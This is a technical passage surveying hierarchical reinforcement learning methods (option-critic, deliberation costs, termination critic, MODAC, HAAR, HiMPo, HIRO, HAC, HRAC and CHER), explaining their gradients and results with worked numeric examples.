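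### Option-critic

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, ask the designer only for the number of options. The agent then adjusts each option's policy and termination function to increase the expected task return, with no subgoals or pseudo-rewards. For the parameters $\theta$ of the option policies, the gradient of the return is

$$\sum_{s,o}\mu(s,o)\sum_a\frac{\partial\pi_o(a\mid s)}{\partial\theta}\,Q_U(s,o,a)$$

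Here $\mu(s,o)$ is a discounted measure of how often the agent is in state $s$ while running option $o$, and $Q_U(s,o,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there, including reward earned after the option stops. An option for leaving a room therefore learns to prefer the door with the higher expected return over the rest of the task, without hand-written values for the states where the option ends.

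For the parameters $\vartheta$ of the termination functions, the gradient is

$$-\sum_{s',o}\mu(s',o)\,\frac{\partial\beta_o(s')}{\partial\vartheta}\,A(s',o),\qquad A(s',o)=Q(s',o)-V(s')$$

where $\beta_o(s')$ is the probability that option $o$ stops on reaching $s'$. In this second formula, $\mu$ pairs each new state with the option that brought the agent there. $Q(s',o)$ is the value of continuing, and $V(s')$ is the value of letting the manager choose again.

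The minus sign follows from the value of arriving in $s'$:

$$(1-\beta)\,Q(s',o)+\beta\,V(s')=Q(s',o)-\beta A(s',o)$$

Suppose continuing is worth 0.50 and choosing again is worth 0.52, so the advantage is −0.02. Raising the stopping probability by 0.1 then increases the expected return by 0.002, so the agent learns to stop more often. If the advantage is positive, it learns to stop less often. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives the same interpretation. The rule is a gradual version of the interruption that Sutton and colleagues described.

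Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid with the goal in the east doorway, then moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task about as fast as two flat methods and recovered faster after the goal moved. Its options were more likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had specified doorways as subgoals. In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, it learned a near-optimal set of options within 40 episodes. With eight options, it outscored DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method with a flat policy, in three of four Atari games.

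### Why options collapse

In the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues had to add 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient because the options would otherwise become shorter and shorter. The trouble is clearest with a greedy manager, which always chooses the option with the highest value. $V(s')$ is then equal to that highest value, so no option can have a positive advantage:

| Option | Value of continuing | Advantage with a greedy manager |
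|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.52 | 0 |
| C | 0.47 | −0.05 |

The gradient makes A and C more likely to stop and doesn't change B's stopping probability. It never makes any option less likely to stop. Value estimates fluctuate during training, so B may look second best for a while. Its stopping probability will then rise, with nothing to bring it back down. If the manager instead picks at random 10% of the time, choosing again is worth slightly less than 0.52, so B's advantage is positive, but only about 0.002.

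Ending an option doesn't reduce the agent's reward, since the manager can immediately choose the same option again. Bacon and colleagues say they expected options to become shorter because single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. But if every option lasts one step, the agent loses the sustained movements that help it explore.

Options can also collapse by becoming redundant. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) explains that the termination function favours only the best option in each state, so the others get little training and one option may end up performing the whole task. The paper proposes making options stop where their behaviour differs most, so that the manager's choice matters.

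### Charging for a switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, discourage short options with a deliberation cost, a charge of $\eta$ each time an option stops and the manager has to choose again. They justify it by the computation that a choice requires. In the termination gradient, the cost is added to the advantage:

$$-\frac{\partial\beta_o(s')}{\partial\vartheta}\,\bigl(A(s',o)+\eta\bigr)$$

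Without the cost, an advantage of −0.02 would teach the agent to stop the option. With a cost of 0.05, the sum is +0.03, so the agent learns to keep the option running. An advantage of −0.08 gives a sum of −0.03, so the agent still learns to stop the option. The cost therefore makes the agent switch less often, by keeping options that are slightly worse than the best one.

In the Atari game Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, options trained without a deliberation cost eventually ended at every step. With the cost, they lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the player must choose a direction. The table shows final scores for a cost of 0.02, applied either to the current switch alone or to expected future switches as well. A3C is the flat method that Harb and colleagues built on.

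| Game | No cost | Present switch only | Future switches too | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 | 285 | 284 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 | 6,800 | 6,723 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 | 383 | 552 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 | 13,970 | 28,766 |

Penalizing only the present switch improved the score in all four games. But it beat A3C only in Amidar, and Harb and colleagues warn that the A3C scores may not be directly comparable because those games began from different starting positions. The results varied erratically with the size of the penalty. When future switches were penalized too, a penalty of 0.005 gave a score of 0 in Hero, and a penalty of 0.01 gave 700 in Asterix, less than with no penalty.

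The right cost also depends on the size of the rewards, since a cost of 0.02 matters less when the values are in the hundreds. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that the agent learns for each state and option.

### Stopping in predictable places

The termination critic, from *The Termination Critic* (2019), no longer trains the termination function on task return. It favours options that end in a predictable place, by maximising

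$$-H(X_f\mid o)$$

where $X_f$ is the state in which option $o$ stops and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An option that always stops in the east hallway has an entropy of 0. One that stops equally often in the east and west hallways has an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the termination critic would push it towards settling on one of them. This gives the option something close to a subgoal without a designer having to name it.

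The objective contains no task reward and is computed for each option separately. An option that always stops in the same useless corner gets the highest value because its stopping point is perfectly predictable, and so do two options that always stop in the same hallway. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) uses a related objective that favours diverse options. *The Termination Critic* also warns of trivial solutions. The calculation requires every option to stop eventually, which is hard to guarantee during learning.

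### Are longer options the source of the gain?

In the four-room grid, option-critic reaches the goal sooner when it has more options. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether this improvement depends on options that last several steps. They trained one agent with learned termination and another whose options always stopped after a single step. With a penalty of 1 per step, the expected number of steps to the goal, out of a maximum of 1,000, was:

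| Number of options | Learned termination | Always stop after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The two agents improved almost equally. With the original reward of 1 at the goal, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12–24% with two options but increased it by 11–37% with eight. Liu and Jing attribute this difference to exploration. If the agent keeps running an option that looks good, the manager has fewer chances to try the others, which matters more when there are many of them.

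They traced the benefit of extra options to a fault in how the option policies learn. Under the original settings, an advantage of just 0.032 can raise an action's probability from 25% to more than 99.9% in one update. The option then almost never tries another action in that state, so it can't learn that a different action is better. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But extra options gave the agent alternatives, and the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

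To test this explanation, Liu and Jing took agents halfway through training and made their options choose a random action 10% of the time. They turned this randomness off for the final test. With one option, the expected number of steps fell from 307 to 55, and all 350 runs improved. With eight options, it rose from 56 to 60. A single option could therefore solve the task once its policy explored enough.

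This is strong evidence about the four-room experiment, where Liu and Jing could calculate the correct actions exactly, but it is less clear how far it extends. In two continuous versions of the task with neural networks, they also found that extra exploration made one option much better, but learned termination had an inconsistent effect. In Atari, Bacon and colleagues had already used a penalty to stop option policies from becoming too deterministic.

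Liu and Jing call the deliberation cost and the termination critic stopgaps because neither removes the reason options drift towards stopping. But their proofs cover only termination functions trained to maximise return, and both remedies change that objective. Liu and Jing leave open whether their analysis would show that either remedy helps.

### MODAC: learning what to reward

Alternatively, each option can again have a pseudo-reward, but one that the agent learns. The idea goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who distinguished the reward that trains an agent from the standard by which its designer judges it. In their account, the optimal reward is the one that leads the agent to do best by that standard, averaged over the environments it might face. This reward can differ from the designer's standard because the agent has limited time and ability. For example, an agent with only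 a few attempts at a maze may find the exit more often if it is also rewarded for reaching doors, even though the designer only cares about the exit.

In *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals*, Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues (2021) calculate how a small change in the pseudo-reward would affect later task return, because training a new agent for every possible pseudo-reward would take far too long. Their agent, MODAC, trains on many tasks and has four networks. The manager network chooses options or single actions, and the other three supply the options' policies, pseudo-rewards and termination functions. Only the manager receives a description of the current task, so each option has to be useful in several tasks.

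In the inner loop, the option policies learn from the current pseudo-rewards. Leaving out the part that trains the value estimates, the update is

$$\theta^o\leftarrow\theta^o+\alpha\,\bigl(G^o_t-v^o(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_{\theta^o}\log\pi^o(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $G^o_t$ is the return from the option's pseudo-reward and $v^o$ is the estimate of that return. The manager learns in the same way from the task reward, minus a switching cost $c$ whenever an option or single action ends. This cost works like the deliberation cost. Without it, the manager could rely on single actions and the agent would have little use for options.

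In the outer loop, the updated agent collects new experience, possibly on a different task. It then adjusts the parameters $\eta^o$ of the pseudo-reward and termination function:

$$\eta^o\leftarrow\eta^o+\alpha_\eta\,\bigl(G^M_t-v^M(s_t,g)\bigr)\,\nabla_{\eta^o}\log\pi^o(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $G^M_t$ is the manager's return, $v^M$ is the estimate of that return, and $g$ is the task. The pseudo-reward doesn't appear in the option's policy, but it affects the policy through the inner updates. Computing the gradient means differentiating back through those updates, which is why Veeriah and colleagues call it a meta-gradient.

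For example, suppose an option learns only from a pseudo-reward and initially goes left or right with equal probability. After one inner update, a pseudo-reward of 0.4 for going right raises the probability of going right to 0.525, while a pseudo-reward of 0.8 raises it to 0.55. If the task gives a reward of 1 for going right, the larger pseudo-reward leads to a higher task return, so the outer loop increases the pseudo-reward. If the task instead rewards going left, the outer loop reduces it.

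Veeriah and colleagues froze the learned options and trained a new manager to use them on unseen tasks. They compared MODAC with a flat agent, a version of option-critic with a deliberation cost, and MLSH, an earlier method that trains a shared set of options on the task reward. In a four-room grid, three of MODAC's four options led into the three rooms that contained the training goals, and the fourth was redundant. The options lasted 5.46 steps on average. On new goals, the manager using MODAC's options learned much faster than the flat agent and also outperformed managers using options from the other two methods. A switching cost of 0.05 worked best.

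They then trained MODAC on small 3D mazes in DeepMind Lab and tested the options in larger ones. On all four sets of tasks, the new manager learned faster than the flat agent, and on three it also reached a higher final reward. It beat option-critic and MLSH on all four. The options lasted about 12 steps, and the manager often used them to explore, then switched to single actions near the goal.

Most of these comparisons leave out the cost of finding the options, which took 200 million frames of experience in DeepMind Lab. In one set of tasks, Veeriah and colleagues repeated the search with only 5 million or 10 million frames and counted them in the total. MODAC still learned faster than the flat agent, so at least there the options repaid the experience it took to find them. Training also took longer on the computer:

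| Agent | Training time in DeepMind Lab |
|---|---|
| Flat agent | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| MLSH | 4 hours 31 minutes |
| Option-critic | 4 hours 46 minutes |
| MODAC | 5 hours 56 minutes |

MODAC's training time was nearly twice the flat agent's. In the test phase, when the options no longer changed, the running times were similar.

### HAAR: paying workers with the manager's advantage

The manager already estimates which situations lead to task reward, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, use those estimates to reward the worker. FeUdal Networks uses the manager's advantage to train the manager's own goals, whereas in their method, HAAR, it becomes the worker's pseudo-reward. The manager chooses one of several skills, the worker follows it for $k$ steps, and each of those steps earns

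$$r^l=\frac{A_h}{k}=\frac{r^h+\gamma_hV_h(s_{t+k})-V_h(s_t)}{k}$$

Here $r^h$ is the task reward collected over the $k$ steps, $V_h$ is the manager's value function, and $\gamma_h$ is its discount factor. Suppose the worker moves from a state with value 4 to one with value 5 in ten steps, with no task reward on the way and $\gamma_h=0.99$. The advantage is $0.99\times5-4=0.95$. Divided equally among the ten steps, this gives the worker a reward of 0.095 per step, even for steps in the wrong direction.

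The formula resembles potential-based shaping, with the manager's value function as the potential and the task reward included. Li and colleagues use the same kind of cancellation to argue that training the worker this way also improves the whole agent. Let $J$ be the expected task return, $\pi$ the old pair of policies and $\tilde\pi$ the new pair. If $i$ counts the manager's decisions, then

$$J(\tilde\pi)=J(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma_h^{\,i}A_h(s_i,a_i)\right]$$

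where $A_h$ is the advantage under the old policies. The worker's expected pseudo-reward is approximately this sum times a positive constant, so increasing one should increase the other. This result, which they call monotonic improvement, depends on several conditions:

- each level's training algorithm must reliably improve its own objective;
- one level must stay fixed while the other learns;
- both discount factors must be close to 1, and $k$ must not be too large.

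In practice, Li and colleagues update both levels from the same batch of experience. They found this about twice as fast as alternating between them, with no loss of performance. However, it breaks the second condition, and each level learns while the other is changing.

They consider the third condition typical, but their own settings fit it poorly. For the approximation to hold, the worker's discount over $k$ steps must be close to the manager's discount over one decision. Both discount factors were 0.99. The ant-like robot's skills started at 100 steps, over which the worker's discount is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, compared with 0.99 for the manager. The skills shortened to 10 steps during training, which brought the worker's discount much closer, to about 0.90. The snake-like swimmer's skills never fell below 500 steps, for a discount of about 0.007. The proof therefore does not explain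 the swimmer's success well, and the experimental results have to be judged without it.

HAAR starts with six skills that the worker learned beforehand with a separate skill-discovery method. In two maze tasks, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal, and the ant lost 10 if it tripped over. HAAR learned faster and finished with better results than SNN4HRL, which uses the same initial skills but keeps them frozen. In the swimmer's maze, HAAR reached the goal in almost every attempt within 200 iterations. TRPO, a flat method, almost never succeeded in either maze. In a third task, where the ant had to collect food and avoid bombs, the flat agent learned to stand still to avoid falling.

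The comparison with SNN4HRL is the most informative because both methods had the same advantage of pre-trained skills, which the flat agent lacked. Pre-training took 500 iterations for the swimmer. HIRO did no better than the flat agent, but here too it lacked the coordinates it needs.

The policies also transferred to a mirrored maze and a spiral one. Training was faster when Li and colleagues transferred only the worker, and faster still when they transferred the manager too. They caution that the robot may have partly memorised the mazes, which were so simple that it might have been able to work out its location.

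### Passing the advantage down several levels

Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend HAAR's idea to teams. Their system, HiMPo, can have a manager at the top, sub-managers in the middle and workers that act in the environment. Agents on the same level exchange messages, and each level sends goals to the one below. The manager earns the average task reward of the workers under the sub-manager it is instructing. A sub-manager earns

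$$\frac{A^{\mu}}{K}+\sum_{j=0}^{\alpha-1}\bar r^{\,w}_{t+j}$$

where $A^\mu$ is the manager's advantage, $K$ is the number of goals the sub-manager sets during one of the manager's goals, and the sum is the task reward that worker $w$ collects over the $\alpha$ steps of its goal. Each worker earns $A^\sigma/\alpha$ per step, where $A^\sigma$ is the sub-manager's advantage.

Suppose the manager's advantage is 6, $K$ is 2, and a worker collects a task reward of 1 during a five-step goal. The sub-manager earns $6/2+1=4$ for that goal. If the sub-manager's own advantage is then 2, the worker earns $2/5=0.4$ at each step. Without the task reward term, the sub-manager would earn the same amount for every worker, so its reward would not show which of its goals had worked.

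Marzi and colleagues prove that each level's reward agrees with the task under conditions similar to HAAR's, and they also train all levels at once in practice. When the hierarchy changes during an episode, they replace the workers' advantage with a modified version that performed better.

They compared three ways of rewarding the workers. In a foraging task, ten agents could eat resources for an immediate reward or deliver them to a fixed place, which prolonged the episode and could bring a higher return later. In a second task, robots earned reward for visiting new cells. The table gives average returns over eight runs for foraging and six for exploration:

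| Worker's reward | Foraging, easy | Foraging, medium | Foraging, hard | Exploration, 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage only | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 | 121 |
| Advantage plus task reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 | 117 |
| Task reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 | 117 |

In the hard foraging task, a worker that learned only from the advantage of the level above performed better than one that learned from the task reward. Adding the task reward to the worker's reward cut the return by two-thirds. Every alternative method that Marzi and colleagues tested on this task learned to eat resources immediately.

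This advantage disappeared in the exploration task, where visiting a new cell brought an immediate reward and all three types of reward gave similar results. The sub-managers still needed the workers' task reward. Without it, the return for seven robots fell from 121 to 67.

### When the task reward is sparse

Before the agent finds any task reward, none of these methods can tell a useful sub-policy from a useless one.

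| Method | What it needs from the task reward | Before the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| Option-critic | Accurate values for continuing each option and for choosing again | All values are equal, so a deliberation cost simply makes options longer |
| MODAC | Training tasks in which a change to an option changes the return | The switching cost is the only signal for the outer loop |
| HAAR and HiMPo | Manager values that distinguish good outcomes from bad ones | The advantage gives the worker no direction |

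HAAR relies on its pre-trained skills to find the first reward. After that, the manager's value estimates can spread quickly because each decision covers many steps, and the worker gets a useful pseudo-reward long before it reaches the goal. But Li and colleagues note that performance depends heavily on how the initial skills are trained, so HAAR still needs good skills from outside the task.

MODAC needs easier tasks to practise on, which in DeepMind Lab were smaller mazes of the same kind. For four Atari games, Veeriah and colleagues used pixel-control tasks like those in UNREAL instead of the game score. They report that a new manager using the resulting options learned the games faster than a flat agent, though in Ms. Pacman the flat agent was faster before levelling off at a lower score. The options were learned from rewards for changing the screen, so their usefulness in the game depended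 on someone choosing suitable practice tasks.

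## Training manager and worker at the same time

Li and colleagues trained both levels of HAAR from the same batch of experience because it was about twice as fast as training them alternately. Most manager-worker systems also train both levels at once, so the manager has to learn what its subgoals lead to while the worker's responses to them are still changing.

### Why old experience misleads the manager

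Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line and can move up to 2 units per step. Each subgoal lasts two steps, and the task gives a reward of 1 if the robot ends at position 4. The manager sets a subgoal of +4. An untrained worker moves +1 and then stands still, so the manager stores a record in which +4 led to position 1 and no reward.

A trained worker would respond to the same request for +4 with two moves of +2 and earn the reward. But if the manager's memory holds nine records from the untrained worker and one from the trained worker, the average reward for that request is 0.1, although the request is now worth 1. This problem is called non-stationarity.

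An agent can avoid this problem by learning only from its latest experience, as FuN does. Nachum and colleagues object that such methods generally need many more steps in the environment than methods that reuse stored experience.

The worker's own records stay correct. If it moves +1 when asked for +4, it ends 3 units short, whichever version of the worker made the move. Training the worker is still difficult because the manager keeps changing which subgoals it sets. As *S3* (2026) points out, each level has to adapt to changes in the other.

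Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measure how far one update of the worker changes the results of the manager's subgoals:

$$d = \sup_{s,g} D_{\text{TV}}\big(p^{(i+1)}(s_{t+k}\mid s,g)\,\big\|\,p^{(i)}(s_{t+k}\mid s,g)\big)$$

Here $p^{(i)}(s_{t+k}\mid s,g)$ is the probability of each state $k$ steps after the manager sets subgoal $g$ in state $s$, with version $i$ of the worker. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is again the total variation distance. If the old worker always ends at position 1, and the new one ends at position 4 in 30% of attempts and at position 1 in the rest, the distance for that subgoal is 0.3.

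They prove that $d$ is small if the worker's policy changes little enough, but their bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose a subgoal lasts $k = 10$ steps, the worker's action probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies, another measure of difference, is at most $\epsilon = 0.01$. Their bound is then about $5 \times 10^{18}$, although $d$ can't exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives $d \le \sqrt{k\epsilon/2}$, or about 0.22. Small updates can therefore add up within a single subgoal, and a stored record may be many updates old.

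### HIRO: relabelling the manager's experience

Nachum and colleagues designed HIRO to reuse old experience by relabelling it, which means replacing the stored subgoal with one that fits what happened. HIRO's manager sets a subgoal as an offset $g_t$ from the current state. After each step, a fixed rule updates the offset so that the target stays in the same place:

$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

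The worker's pseudo-reward is minus its remaining distance from the target:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

On the line, a trained worker that moves +2 twice receives rewards of −2 and then 0. The untrained worker receives −3 at both steps. The untrained worker can therefore learn that moving further is better before it ever reaches a subgoal.

To relabel a record, HIRO looks for the subgoal $\tilde g_t$ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current worker. If the worker explores by adding normally distributed noise to its chosen action, this means maximising

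$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i - \mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is a recorded action, $\mu(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is the action the current worker would choose in the same state, and $c$ is the number of steps per subgoal. In the example, the recorded actions were +1 and 0. Suppose the current worker moves straight towards its target at up to 2 units per step:

| Candidate subgoal | Current worker's choices in the recorded states | Score |
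|---|---|---|
| +4 | +2, +2 | −2.5 |
| +2 | +2, +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1, 0 | 0 |

HIRO therefore replaces +4 with +1. The new record is correct for the current worker, since a request for +1 leads to position 1. This works because the environment responds only to the actions, so the same actions would have produced the same result under any subgoal.

Checking every possible subgoal would take too long, so HIRO tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random subgoals centred on that change.

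*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) identifies a drawback of relabelling. Once +1 replaces +4, the record no longer provides a direct estimate of the value of setting +4 as the subgoal, which the manager needs to decide whether to set it again. The paper instead proposes updating the value of the original subgoal under the current worker.

Nachum and colleagues tried other corrections in preliminary experiments, but none worked as well as relabelling. One method kept the original subgoal and weighted each record by how much more likely the current worker was than the old one to take the recorded actions, which made learning too noisy. For example, if the current worker is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, the record gets a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

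### HIRO's results

The main tests used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant. In Ant Gather, it earns a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 for each bomb. In Ant Maze, it must go through a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, walking straight ahead pushes a block into the robot's path, so it must first go around the block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, it must push a block into a chasm and use it as a bridge. The last three tasks give a reward at every step based on the robot's distance from the target.

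The table shows the mean performance of the best policy from each of ten runs. Scores for Ant Gather are apples minus bombs, and the other columns show success rates.

| Method | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Approximate version of FuN | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SNN4HRL | 1.92 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| VIME, a flat agent with an exploration bonus | 1.42 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

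HIRO used 10 million steps, whereas SNN4HRL used 40 million, including pre-training. The comparison with FuN is less reliable because FuN's code was not available, so Nachum and colleagues added its main features to their own system but left out its special memory network. They also failed to get reasonable results from option-critic, probably because its sub-policies had to learn to walk from the task reward alone.

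Training HIRO's manager on old records without relabelling them often worked well, and relabelling brought a clear benefit mainly on the harder Ant Push and Ant Fall tasks. A flat version of the agent made almost no progress, so much of HIRO's advantage must come from something other than relabelling. Later experiments on hierarchy address what that is.

Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This removes non-stationarity for the manager but hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed different movements at different stages. On Ant Gather, which requires similar movement throughout, the frozen worker outperformed HIRO. They conclude that their correction is still imperfect.

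### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: learning as if the worker were perfect

In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) present Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which trains each manager as if the level below already reached its subgoals perfectly. The manager can then learn a good sequence of subgoals while the worker learns to reach them.

HAC can have more than two levels. Each level sets a target state for the one below, which has at most $H$ attempts to reach it. The manager gets a reward of −1 for each subgoal that doesn't bring it to its own goal and 0 for the one that does, so it learns to use as few subgoals as possible.

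Suppose the task is now to reach position 8, and the manager asks for position 4. With $H = 2$, the untrained worker gets only to position 1. HAC can store three kinds of record from this attempt:

| Record | Stored subgoal | Stored goal | Reward | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight action | Position 1 | Position 8 | −1 | Shows where a successful request for position 1 leads |
| Hindsight goal | Position 1 | Position 1 | 0 | Provides an example of success |
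| Subgoal test | Position 4 | Position 8 | −2 | Discourages a request that the worker failed to reach |

The hindsight action replaces the requested subgoal with the state the worker reached. In this example, HIRO and HAC both end up with position 1, but the two methods can give different results. If the current worker covers only half of any distance requested, HIRO would favour +2 as the subgoal for a movement of +1, because that request would lead the current worker to move +1. HAC would store +1, because it assumes a perfect worker that goes exactly where the manager asks.

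HAC uses hindsight goals at every level. They extend Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that turns failed attempts into examples of success by treating a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Without them, a manager or worker that receives a reward of 0 only when it reaches its goal might never have a success to learn from.

With hindsight, every stored subgoal is one that the worker reached within $H$ attempts, so the manager gets no evidence about more distant subgoals. Its network may mistakenly give them high values, in which case the manager sets subgoals that no worker could reach in time.

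HAC prevents this with subgoal tests. On 30% of requests, the worker must follow its current policy without exploration noise. If it misses, the manager receives a penalty of $-H$, and the record counts no later rewards. Tests have different effects on three groups of subgoals:

- If no worker could reach the subgoal in time, its value falls towards $-H$.
- If the current worker can reach it, the tests change little.
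- If only a better worker could reach it, the value is a mixture of the hindsight estimate and the penalty.

In the last case, hindsight records usually outnumber tests. If nine hindsight records give a subgoal a value of −3 and one failed test gives it −10, the average is −3.7, so the manager will still prefer it to a subgoal worth −5. But a failed test can also become outdated, because it reflects the worker's ability at the time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), another paper on the method, acknowledges that the manager can receive conflicting information but says the conflict should fade as the worker settles.

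Levy and colleagues found that without subgoal tests, managers always learned to set unrealistic subgoals, which had high values. They found that penalizing every miss, even when exploration noise might have caused it, also performed much worse than HAC. They suggest that managers then choose subgoals that are too close, since noise is less likely to spoil a short movement. The task then needs a longer sequence of subgoals, which takes longer to learn.

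### More levels, and the comparison with HIRO

Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels in grid worlds and on simulated robots, including a pendulum, a robot arm and an ant in four rooms. In every task, the three-level agent performed best and the one-level, or flat, agent performed worst. The flat agent also used Hindsight Experience Replay, so hindsight alone does not explain the difference.

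Two-level HAC also significantly outperformed HIRO on the pendulum, the arm and an ant that had to reach a target. HIRO did not use hindsight goals at either level, and these help when the agent is rewarded only for reaching its goal. The comparison therefore does not show how much of HAC's advantage came from hindsight goals and how much from assuming a perfect worker.

Other researchers got a different ranking. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared relabelling methods over five runs in a U-shaped ant maze. Both HIRO's and HAC's methods sped up learning, but HIRO's did better. Kreidieh and colleagues found that HAC could not solve a task in which a two-legged robot dribbles a football, even after they changed it to use offsets, distance rewards and the same learning algorithm as the other methods. But *Learning Functionally Decomposed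 Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) found all three of HAC's techniques effective and adopted them.

One possible explanation is that HAC suits tasks where success means reaching a goal and useful rewards are otherwise rare. "Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping" points to a stricter limit, which is that HAC's correction works only if the manager's reward doesn't depend on the worker's path. Suppose a robot loses reward for crossing a wet floor on its way to the kitchen. A poor worker may cross the wet floor where a perfect worker would go around it. Replacing the subgoal with the kitchen door can't recover the reward the better route would have earned.

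Hindsight for the worker also has mixed results. In HIRO, relabelling the worker's records with random subgoals sped up learning at first, but performance soon levelled off. Nachum and colleagues suspect that the worker had to learn to reach almost any subgoal instead of just those the manager set. HIRO's distance reward already measures the worker's progress, so its worker needs artificial successes less than one rewarded only for reaching the subgoal.

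### Keeping subgoals within reach

Relabelling changes the subgoals recorded in the manager's past experience, but it doesn't prevent the manager from choosing new ones that are too far away. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with HRAC, which encourages the manager to choose subgoals that the worker could reach before the next one is set.

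HRAC measures distance in steps, not in a straight line. The distance from state $s_1$ to state $s_2$ is

$$d_{\text{st}}(s_1,s_2)=\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[T_{s_1s_2}\mid\pi\right]$$

where $T_{s_1s_2}$ is the number of steps before policy $\pi$ first reaches $s_2$. If each subgoal lasts $k$ steps, the manager should choose one at a distance of at most $k$.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this restriction need not reduce task reward if each action has a predictable result, every state can be reached from every other, and the worker is optimal. Suppose a subgoal is 40 steps away and the worker has ten steps before it receives the next subgoal. The manager can instead choose the state ten steps along the shortest path to the distant subgoal. The worker will take the same ten actions as before, because any part of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. *Adjacency constraint for efficient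 hierarchical reinforcement learning* extends the analysis to environments with random transitions, where the restriction may reduce reward, but by no more than a limit that depends on those transitions.

In practice, HRAC subtracts a penalty from the manager's objective:

$$\eta\max\left(\frac{d_{\text{st}}(s,g)}{k}-1,\;0\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $k = 10$, a subgoal eight steps away has no penalty, and one 25 steps away has a penalty of $1.5\eta$.

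Calculating exact distances can be as hard as learning the best worker, so HRAC only estimates whether a state is within $k$ steps. It records which pairs of states the agent has travelled between within $k$ steps. A network then learns to place the two states in each of these pairs close together and the states in other pairs further apart.

Experience from earlier versions of the worker is useful here. If any version has travelled from the hallway to the kitchen in eight steps, that route remains possible even if the current worker would take another one. But if no version has found a short route between two places, the trip may look too long until one does.

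HRAC learned faster and performed better than HIRO and the other methods on four of five tasks, with five runs each. On the fifth, a small maze with frequent rewards, it matched HIRO. HRAC still outperformed HIRO when Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the ant's position.

They compared the distance penalty with a version that gave the manager a negative reward for out-of-range subgoals, much as HAC does. The distance penalty worked better. They attribute this to its gradient, which the manager can use to work out how to change a subgoal, while a negative reward only indicates that the choice was bad.

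The method still depends on a manageable subgoal space. All the tests used the robot's two-dimensional position as the subgoal, and for the ants Zhang and colleagues divided the map into squares. Recording every pair of close states would be impractical in a very large state space.

### Rewarding the manager for the worker's success

A subgoal can be close enough for an ideal worker and still too hard for the current one. Early in training, the manager can't tell whether a subgoal led to a poor result because it was a bad choice or because the worker failed to reach it. Kreidieh and colleagues address this in their system, CHER, by including the worker's pseudo-reward in the manager's objective:

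$$J'_m = J_m + \lambda J_w$$

Here $J_m$ is the manager's expected task return, $J_w$ is the worker's expected return from its pseudo-reward, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the worker's return. FuN adds task reward to the worker's objective, whereas CHER adds the worker's reward to the manager's objective.

Suppose the manager values each subgoal at its expected task return plus $\lambda$ times the worker's pseudo-reward. A distant subgoal has an expected task return of 0.30, but the worker misses it by 3, for a pseudo-reward of −3. A closer subgoal has an expected task return of 0.28, and the worker reaches it exactly, for a pseudo-reward of 0. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the distant subgoal is worth 0.27 and the closer one 0.28, so the manager chooses the closer one. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the distant subgoal is worth 0.285, so the manager chooses it instead. If $\lambda$ is too large, the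 manager may choose subgoals because they are easy to reach, even when they do little for the task.

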